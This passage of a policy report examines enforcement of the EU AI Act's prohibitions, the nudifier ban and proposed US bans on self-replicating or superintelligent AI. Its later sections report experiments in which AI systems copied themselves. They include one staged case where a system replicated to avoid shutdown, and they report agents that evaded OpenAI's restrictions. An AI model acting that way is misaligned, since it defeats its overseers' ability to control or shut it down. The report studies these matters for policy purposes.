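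The exceptions also raise questions of quantity. The Commission would not let police scan everyone entering a festival to find people on a general list of wanted criminals. It might let them look for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they had his photograph and reason to believe he would be there. It does not say whether a search for ten such men would be too broad.

### What happens to a system that just misses

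According to *Chapter II*, an unofficial guide to the Act's prohibitions, no assessment, paperwork or consent can make a prohibited practice lawful. That is true once a practice meets all the conditions of a prohibition, but consent can determine whether it meets them. For example, the new ban doesn't cover an intimate image made with the subject's consent, and the European Commission would allow a language app to use subliminal techniques on learners who knowingly agree to them.

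Many systems that fall just outside a prohibition are in the Act's next tier, "high-risk" AI. These include emotion recognition aimed at customers, credit scoring and police searches of recorded footage. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. But lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most of the uses discussed here, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Until then, whether a system falls just inside or just outside a prohibition matters more than the Act's design suggests.

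Other laws prohibit some of what the AI Act allows. The Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket that it could not use live facial recognition against shoplifters, although Article 5 would not have prohibited this. A French court rejected a pilot of facial recognition at two schools because badges would have been enough. Manipulation that causes too little harm to fall under the AI Act's ban may still break EU consumer law, which the European Commission notes has no threshold of significant harm. A company that designs its product to stay just below the AI Act's threshold could still be acting illegally, though it would avoid the largest fines.

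### How other countries write their bans

Banning uses, as the EU does, is also common elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the EU and nineteen countries that have some influence in AI regulation but no developer of the most advanced models. It identifies 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in laws, official guidance, strategies and bills. Of these, 90 concern what people do with a system, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 forbid a harmful result.

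About half of the bans on use (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capability (roughly five). Ten of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, where non-binding ethics principles account for much of the material on losing control of AI. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition anywhere that takes effect at a defined level of capability.

Only about half of the use bans and two fifths of the capability bans specify a way to detect breaches. Across all 127 prohibitions, 56% do not mention detection. Those that do usually rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only about eight identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans specify a means of detection less often than conditional ones, with 27 of the 39 specifying none. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to come from criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on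 complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

That supports the EU's qualified wording, since about 90% of the EU prohibitions in the study are conditional and most name a means of detection. But the figures need some care, because the study left out military rules, the United States and China, and counted a sentence in an ethics charter the same as a section of the AI Act. It also recorded only what the texts require, not whether anyone carries it out.

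### Too narrow or too vague

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal to use within the EU. A firm could sell offices abroad an emotion recognition system that no European office may use. The Act regulates the European market, which explains this gap but hardly justifies it if these practices violate human dignity, as the Act's preamble states.

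The list is also narrow on catastrophic risks. Article 5 does not ban AI that helps people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. The Act deals with those dangers mainly through duties on the makers of the largest models. Other countries have not gone much further. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking, among the EU's prohibitions and those of other countries.

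EDRi calls the 2026 additions to the list of prohibited practices rushed and says lawmakers bypassed the Act's review procedure. In comments to the Council of the EU, Ireland supported new bans on intimate images and child abuse material, while Finland opposed adding prohibitions at that stage because this would delay the amendment and leave companies less certain of what to expect.

The complaint about vagueness applies most clearly to companies that build software for their own use. The Act exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but the guidelines count some "in-house development" as putting a system into service. The Future of Privacy Forum reasonably asks for clarification. If a company builds an emotion recognition system for its own offices, the exemption must end somewhere between the first prototype and the day the system goes into use.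 The guidelines partly settle where, because they exclude real-world testing from the exemption unless it takes place under the Act's special testing schemes, so a trial on actual employees would not normally count as exempt research.

The Future of Privacy Forum also asks which law would prevail if EU data protection rules allowed an automated decision that the AI Act prohibits. The European Commission partly answers this when it discusses sorting people by race or belief, where it treats the prohibition as a further restriction on what data protection law permits. More generally, the Commission responds to complaints about vagueness with its guidelines, which it promises to revise as cases accumulate.

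More examples will help companies whose products resemble them, but will help less with new kinds of product. Article 5's loose wording is an advantage for those. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that because Article 5 describes practices, it can also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and forms of AI that do not exist yet. A more exact list would have given companies more certainty in 2025, but lawmakers would probably have had to amend it more often.

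## What has happened since the EU prohibitions took effect

The eight original prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and lawmakers have had to add two more. Enforcement began much later, and for the first eighteen months the authorities lacked most of the powers the AI Act gives them. The record up to December 2026 therefore consists largely of preparations, one official review and one obvious gap in the list of prohibitions.

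### Why there are two enforcement dates

Some accounts date the enforcement of the prohibitions to August 2025 and others to August 2026, and both dates have a basis in the AI Act. The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, by which date each member state had to set fines for prohibited practices in its own law. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the same day as the deadline for appointing market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale obey the rules. But the chapter that lets these authorities investigate AI systems has applied only since 2 August 2026, so for a year hardly anyone could use the Act to inspect a company, even though the company could find out what fines it might face.

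According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, people harmed by a prohibited practice could ask a national court to enforce Article 5 as soon as the prohibitions took effect, without waiting for an authority to act. They could also request an interim injunction. These options are little use to someone who doesn't know about the system, such as a job applicant who is unaware that software is scoring their enthusiasm in a video interview.

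Enforcement is now split three ways, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities handle the rest, which probably includes most of the specialised software that an office or a school might buy.

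Many member states were late to designate their national authorities. In May 2026, nine months after the deadline, the Commission wrote that member states were still designating them. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur has had the role since the summer and has received more than 40 new posts for it. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of Meta and Google, but its AI Office was five months old in December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

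In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the newest bans. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) adds that Belgium had chosen its telecommunications regulator for the central role, but its parliament had set no date to vote on the necessary law. Austria had named no authority by 2 December, sixteen months after the deadline, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from the Austrian Green party. Prohibitions that depend on phrases like "significant harm" rely heavily on an authority to interpret and apply them, so without one, companies lack guidance as well as inspections.

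The Commission reported no fines or findings of a breach under Article 5 in its August announcement or in the press release it issued when the newest bans began to apply. The AI Office may not start with fines anyway. According to the law firm WSGR, the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" when it has doubts about a company that makes general-purpose models, and may use its formal powers if those fail.

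### The Commission's first review

The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibitions needs changing. The first result was the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May. The Commission set two conditions for reviewing the list. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without already falling under Article 5, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

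Even when both conditions hold, the Commission can't add a prohibition itself, because changing Article 5 takes a new law. It can extend the list of high-risk uses and adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models by its own decision, subject to objections from Parliament and the member states. Under this Act, the threshold is therefore much easier to update than the bans.

The Commission collected three kinds of evidence, starting with the views of member states. When their representatives met in May 2025, most saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that the prohibitions had applied for barely three months. One country suggested banning AI meant to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought existing cybersecurity law seemed to cover the danger and marked the idea for monitoring.

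A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents (fewer than 60) proposed new prohibitions. The consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, and the European Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the existing prohibitions, so fewer of the other 90% may have been satisfied than this figure suggests.

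Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to migration, where it is allowed but classed as high-risk. The Commission declined for the time being because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, so such evidence was unlikely to exist yet.

The largest body of evidence was a set of 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development collected them through a monitor that uses AI to gather reports from public sources, mostly the news media. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The European Commission examined about 30% closely, or roughly 1,140 incidents. About two thirds of those, or about 760, either fell under Article 5 or were similar enough for the Commission to consider whether the list of prohibitions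 should cover them.

Not all of those 760 incidents were violations. The monitor covers the whole world, and many of its summaries were too short for the Commission to tell whether a prohibition applied. Thirteen of the seventeen months were before the prohibitions took effect, so the figures can't show whether the bans made any of the practices rarer. They are more useful for showing what the list of prohibitions covers. Some incidents involved practices that Article 5 clearly addresses, such as emotion recognition at work. Others involved scams, such as those using a faked video of a relative, which the manipulation ban might cover if the victim lost enough money. The Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" financial harm before it decides whether the wording is adequate.

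In its first annual review, the Commission admitted that "there is a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions" and said that a more substantive evaluation would have to wait until they had applied for at least a year. They had applied for more than fifteen months when the review was published. The discrepancy seems to arise because the consultations and incident data dated from the middle of 2025, so the review was a year out of date when it appeared.

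### Grok and the gap in the list

The review did find one clear gap, sexual deepfakes. Nudifier apps had been spreading for years, and in 2023 fake nudes of schoolgirls caused a scandal in Spain. By 2026, Köver observes, the apps were simple enough for children to use. A typical one requires only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and the first few pictures are free.

Most of these services belonged to small and obscure companies. Then, in late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs in response to a short typed request. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample of Grok's pictures, so it could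 be too high or too low.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, should have helped, because it already required X and other very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

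In January 2026 X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. The investigation was still open in early December.

The European Commission concluded that the AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover these systems, even though the Act's loose wording is supposed to let the prohibitions cover new products. Both bans concern systems that lead someone into harmful behaviour, and they don't apply because a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her has not been led into anything. She may not even know that the picture exists. The drafters had thought mostly about harm to the person using a system, or to people on whom an employer, a school or the police use it, and much less about what one private person might do to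 another.

Members of the European Parliament pressed for a new prohibition, and lawmakers added it to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the AI Act. They adopted the package in July 2026 and gave companies until 2 December to adapt.

| Starting point | Months until the ban applied |
|---|---|
| Scandal over fake nudes of Spanish schoolgirls, September 2023 | 38 |
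| Original prohibitions begin to apply, February 2025 | 22 |
| Last incidents in the Commission's review, May 2025 | 18 |
| Height of the Grok episode, January 2026 | 11 |
| Amendment enters into force, July 2026 | 4 |

Eleven months is quick for EU legislation, but Parliament and the member states were lucky that a suitable bill was already under negotiation. The 38 months are harder to excuse, because the Spanish scandal broke while negotiators were still working on the original AI Act, which they agreed in December 2023. They dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which do little for a person depicted in a fake nude.

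A cap on training compute would not have closed the gap any sooner. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion can run on a home computer, and a limit low enough to prevent them would also have stopped much harmless AI.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition and would prefer vigorous enforcement of existing law. This is persuasive for Grok, because X is a large company with known duties and its report left out the obvious risk, but less so for small websites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that the Digital Services Act puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often based outside the EU. The older rules also work only after the harm is done, and they rely on victims to find and report the pictures.

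Shultz and colleagues searched 200 such websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The researchers found live manipulated images of only eight of the 50, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier. A ban on AI systems may not cover these pages because they generate nothing themselves. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the new rules cover them.

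### What counts as a safeguard

The new prohibitions apply to general chatbots and image generators as well as to apps that advertise nudes. Nearly any good image generator could produce a nude, so the rule has to exempt those designed to prevent this. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a provider may still sell a system with "adequate technical safeguards", such as safe prompt design or tools that detect abuse.

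This makes a ban that sounds absolute a matter of degree. OpenAI and Google, for example, block requests to show someone naked, but Köver notes that users can get around the blocks. A filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts would let through a thousand pictures in a million, and a developer can't tell from the word "adequate" whether that is good enough. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions, but they are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had a final version.

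Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that the nudifier sites' main precaution is to make users tick a box or click through a warning to confirm that they have consent. This is a much weaker safeguard than a filter. The amended Act, as quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, requires "explicit consent" from the person in the picture for that particular image, and an uploader's tick is at best a claim that such consent exists.

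Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic portrait of a fictitious woman or man. Using a real person's photograph without permission would have caused the harm they were investigating. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person in it without payment, and six displayed a nude for free.

The result is damning but doesn't prove a violation, because the prohibition doesn't seem to cover invented adults, and a site could in theory accept the test picture and still refuse a real one. The Austrian Greens went further than the evidence when they announced that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards. Mantzarlis says only that it isn't clear the sites can prevent abuse. He suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test them with real pictures donated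 by volunteers. An authority with investigative powers could demand such access if it can find the company that runs the site.

Models that anyone can download raise a different problem. At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes freely available. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, had warned lawmakers against making the developers of open models liable for every misuse by strangers, arguing that this would hamper research and leave the market to a few large companies. According to Köver, the new rules take account of this by making anyone who strips the safeguards out of an open model responsible for the result as if it were a new system. That seems fair, but it moves the duty from a well-known developer to someone who may be anonymous.

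An audit found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on 2 December, the first day of the new prohibitions. It was part of research that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned, and one of them, Lena Schilling, compared the ban to a speed limit without cameras. One day is a short time to judge enforcement, although the sites' operators had known the date since July.

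The Commission also acted that day, but mostly under the older Digital Services Act. *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes requests for information that it sent under that act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudifiers from spreading through their services. Starting there is sensible because a few app stores and search engines are easier to supervise than scores of websites that can move to a new address. But the requests also lend some support to Vergnolle's view, since the Commission could have sent them without the new ban.

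### Hungary and the cases under older laws

Hungary posed the most direct challenge to an original prohibition. In March 2025, a month after Article 5 began to apply, its parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Budapest Pride and similar events. The law also let police use facial recognition to identify people who committed any petty offence, including attending a banned march, which carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

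A petty offence is not among the serious crimes for which Article 5 permits live facial recognition, so the Hungarian searches would be illegal if they were live. The police send pictures to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official databases. Hungarian and European rights groups argued that the institute could return an answer so fast that the search was effectively live. The government could reply that comparing a recorded picture is a later search, which Article 5 does not ban. The Act does not define the "significant" delay that separates a later search from a live one, so either side could be right.

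The march took place on 28 June 2025, with a crowd that most estimates put above 100,000. The police later said that they would not penalise those who had attended. Article 5 probably deserves little credit for this. The crowd was enormous, the event had attracted attention across Europe, and no authority could yet have used the Act's powers of investigation. The prohibition had not deterred parliament from passing the law. The threat of facial recognition can also keep people at home even if the police never run a search.

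Data protection authorities have been acting against the same sorts of system for longer. In September 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces scraped from the internet, a practice the AI Act now also prohibits. France, Italy and Greece had each fined the company €20 million in 2022. Clearview, an American firm without an office in the EU, disputes that European data protection law applies to it, a problem that the AI Act's higher maximum fine will not solve.

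In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded phone calls. Article 5 would not have prohibited this, because the bank was analysing customers. In October 2025 the Italian authority ordered the company behind Clothoff, a nudifier, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The order came fourteen months before the AI Act's ban applied, but it covered only one company. Mantzarlis found that most of the largest nudifiers were still reachable from Italy when that ban began.

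These decisions are evidence that European authorities can act against such systems, but not that the AI Act's prohibitions work, because all of the decisions rest on other laws.

### Whether the bans have deterred anyone

The Act's maximum fines should be high enough to worry a large company, and at least one employer has probably dropped plans for emotion recognition since 2025. But a decision not to buy a product leaves no public record. Showing deterrence would require evidence that a company changed its plans because of the prohibition.

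The best candidate so far for an effect of the ban is the one leading nudifier that had disappeared by 2 December. NewsIreland.EU reports that the site was governed by Estonian law. That would fit if the threat of a fine works best on companies legally based in the EU. The timing also fits, but the owner may have closed the site for other reasons.

Other changes came before the ban, so they can't be counted as its effects. X restricted Grok in January 2026 after a public outcry and under threat from other laws, when no AI Act prohibition covered what Grok was doing. Large developers also had filters against sexual images before lawmakers proposed the ban. The ban may usefully discourage them from weakening those filters, though again nobody would be able to observe that effect.

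Better evidence on nudifiers should be available soon. The ten largest sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, out of more than 38 million worldwide, according to traffic figures Mantzarlis cites. If the ban works, EU visits should fall during 2027 while visits from elsewhere hold steady. Some users will disguise their location and inflate the foreign total, so the comparison will be rough. No similar data exists for emotion recognition in offices. A researcher would have to persuade suppliers to reveal their European sales from before and after February 2025.

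## Bans on abilities: self-replication, self-improvement and superintelligence

The EU's prohibitions mostly apply once someone sells or uses a system for a forbidden purpose. People who fear that AI could escape human control think that may be too late, because a dangerous enough system might do damage while its developer is still testing it. They would rather ban systems with certain abilities, chiefly the ability to copy themselves, improve themselves or outperform people at most mental work. Hardly any such bans are law yet, so the evidence about them comes from declarations, experiments and bills.

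### Four meanings of self-replication

An AI system self-replicates if it makes a separate, running copy of itself without human help. A separate copy would keep running even if the model's provider turned off its servers. Without the word "separate", the definition would cover a lot of ordinary software, including AI agents, which often start more instances of the same model on the provider's servers to split up a long task.

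A ban on self-replication could forbid any of four things:

- the ability, so that a system breaks the rule if it could copy itself, even if it never has
- an attempt, whether or not the copy works
- success in a test, where researchers see a system make a working copy in a laboratory
- spread in the world, where copies run on outside computers beyond the developer's control

A law against lock-picking would involve the same choice. It could forbid knowing how to pick a lock, trying someone's door, opening a practice lock in a class, or burgling houses.

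If a law against self-replication punishes success in a test, a developer can stay legal by not running the test. If it punishes attempts, a capable system is legal until it tries to copy itself. If it punishes only spread, it may not apply until nobody can recall the copies. Banning the ability itself avoids these problems, but it requires developers to show that a system cannot replicate, which tests may never establish.

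### From Beijing to the Global Call

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed, called for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing went further and made self-replication a red line, meaning a limit that its advocates regard as absolute. Their statement rules out any AI that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer could not escape the rule by calling the copy a new model.

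*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the sentence in full in its list of interview questions, but elsewhere shortens it to say that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The short version forbids the act, while the full version forbids the ability. A system that could copy itself but never did would break only the full version. A system that copied itself unaided because its owner had asked it to would also break only the full version.

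In September 2025 the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it. It asks governments to agree on international red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026, but lets governments choose the lines. The organisers' examples include a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, which is again a ban on an ability. Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call is binding or sets a test for whether a system has the ability.

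### What the 2025 experiments measured

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai soon announced that AI had crossed the line. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models, each combined with the same software for planning and running commands. They told each system to replicate itself onto a simulated computer inside a laboratory server, without explaining how or helping it along the way. Each system had ten attempts, and an attempt succeeded if the copy ran and answered requests.

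Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves in at least one of ten attempts. The success rate was one in ten at 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, and seven in ten at 123 billion. Only models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, succeeded. Self-replication therefore seems to come with general competence, which makes it hard to ban on its own. The count of 11 may be too low, because a system that succeeds once in twenty tries on average would fail all ten about 60% of the time.

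Pan and colleagues mainly tested models that anyone can download. They left out OpenAI's and Google's closed models because those run on company servers, so a copy of the surrounding software would still depend on the original model. By this definition, a closed model cannot replicate unless it first obtains its own weights, the file of its parameters. A ban on self-replication could therefore allow a very capable model behind good security but prohibit a much weaker one as soon as its developer published its weights.

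OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached a more reassuring conclusion by testing parts of the task separately. Between April 2024 and February 2025, they reported that Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini could complete only a few of the important parts. Pan and colleagues at Fudan note that even their best models ranked well below Gemini 1.0 and o1 on many public leaderboards, yet these weaker models completed the whole task. The most likely explanation is that the tests measured different things. Pan and colleagues also used different planning software, and they suggest that the companies' tests may have understated what the companies' models could do.

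The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested self-replication more broadly in *RepliBench* (2025). Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running for a long time. Of the five leading models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

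The Fudan and British results are compatible. Whether AI had crossed the red line by the spring of 2025 depends on how the line is defined.

| What the ban forbids | Had AI crossed the line? |
|---|---|
| The ability to make a working copy on a computer within reach | Yes, for 11 of the 32 systems that Pan and colleagues tested |
| The ability to find resources, pass identity checks and survive outside as well | No, according to *RepliBench* |
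| Attempting to copy itself when nobody has asked | Yes, in a situation that the Fudan researchers staged |
| Success in a test | Yes |
| Spread in the world | Neither study could show this |

In the staged situation, Pan and colleagues at least once saw a system working on an unrelated task copy itself elsewhere after learning that people planned to shut it down. Of the copying they reported, only this violates even the short version of the Beijing line, because in the main experiment the researchers had asked for the copies. It shows that such behaviour is possible, but a single success is little evidence of how often it would happen.

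More recent incidents concern control rather than copying. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to evade the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Neither account mentions an agent copying its weights to another computer. A ban on self-replication might therefore not have covered any of these incidents, even though they are closer to what its supporters fear than a successful copy inside a laboratory server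 is.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, clause by clause

The American bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban superintelligence, ban any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics, and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. The bill does not depend on a system's ability to copy itself.

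The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to disempower humanity, which, according to Sanders and Casar, includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Inspectors could not safely test for this ability or for the similar one in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

The other part compares AI with people, and accounts differ on whether it includes systems that only match human performance. The summary that Sanders and Casar published with their first announcement covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the finished bill, describes systems that exceed human ability.

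AI companies use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean roughly AI that matches people. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra did qualify, a ban on AI that matches people would have covered it, but a ban on AI that exceeds them might not have.

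Either word leaves open which people the system must match. A model may translate better than most adults but worse than a professional translator. Experts would also have to argue in court about how many tasks make up the "broad range" in the definition.

Because superintelligence is hard to recognise, the ban would probably depend mostly on the precursor characteristics. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. In their first announcement, the sponsors also named "subverting shutdown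 commands" among the abilities they wanted to ban.

Some of these traits identify danger much better than others. Few people would defend a system that helps design nerve agents. But a poker program deceives its opponents whenever it bluffs, and an AI agent that rewrites its own tools to finish a job faster arguably modifies its own functions.

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists the six. The phrase would add little if courts treated the list as complete. If they treated it as examples, the ban could cover almost any advance, since a better memory or a cheaper training method could lead to superintelligence too. "Could" also sets no minimum probability. Researchers who disagree about how anyone might build superintelligence would disagree about which characteristics could lead to it.

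According to Schlangen, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the traits. Investors would be liable, as would a hobbyist who had downloaded such a model. The ban would also cover deployment inside the company that built the system. This could matter a lot, because companies might not sell the systems that worry the sponsors most. Field and colleagues found that, of 20 researchers with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research in-house, while only a fifth expected a public release.

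Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. One reason to cover recklessness in a ban on abilities is that developers often cannot know what a model can do until they have trained it, and a law that punished only intent would give them an incentive not to find out. Punishing recklessness encourages them to check early, but it could also send an engineer to prison for an ability nobody had planned.

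### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

Schlangen's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would make the leading companies' current models illegal. In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. Schlangen points out that a system that automates research breaks the rule however much it speeds things up. The objection therefore doesn't depend on whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, which is still arguable even after the non-profit evaluator METR estimated in November that AI was a major cause of faster progress at Anthropic.

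The sponsors have answered this objection only in part. Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" AI might bring. That is a fair answer for most AI, since a program that reads X-rays has none of the listed traits. But it does not address the most capable general-purpose models, which may also be the ones medical researchers most want to use.

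The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. In their September announcement, they argue that the leading companies are already losing control of their models, and note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. On this view, a law that stops today's leading models only holds the companies to their promises. The new department would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might be able to keep a model that it had made unable to hack, if there is a reliable way to do that. But if the sponsors do intend to prohibit existing models, it is misleading to describe the bill as a ban on "superintelligence".

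Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps for years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said the sponsors deserved credit but asked for "a more measured approach".

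Casar acknowledged that some in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the domestic ban would not depend on one. Casar argued that no other industry sets its own limits according to its tolerance for risk. A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, though Fortune considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

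### Narrower bans on self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. He told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican support. This shorter bill could avoid many of the doubtful cases by leaving out deception and the other broad traits.

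However, when asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The closest thing to a definition is the trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which covers far more than AI that improves itself without people.

Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed described a gradual path to automated AI research. AI tools first make human researchers faster, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and eventually run whole projects alone. A ban on greatly accelerating research could apply near the beginning of this path, when a programmer is only working several times faster. A ban on recursive self-improvement in the strict sense would apply near the end. To set a ban between these points, a lawmaker would have to decide how much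 human involvement is enough, which is a question of degree, like "some gas" in Schelling's account of wartime limits.

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to banning an act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, cites CNBC's report on a summary that Khanna shared before introducing the bill. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. Researchers could presumably still use AI as an assistant. The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity, so it would eventually become a licensing system.

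Khanna's bill would also make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches or activity logs. A prosecutor could more easily prove that someone switched off a log than that a model "could lead to" superintelligence. But a system might become dangerous even with every log running.

California may act sooner than Congress. On 7 December 2026 a state senator introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Another federal proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the government to track AI self-improvement through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It would not ban anything. One of its sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, wants this done before AI "outruns our ability to measure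 it". Measuring first is reasonable because none of the bans has a settled definition, but measurement would not stop a company that was moving too fast.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

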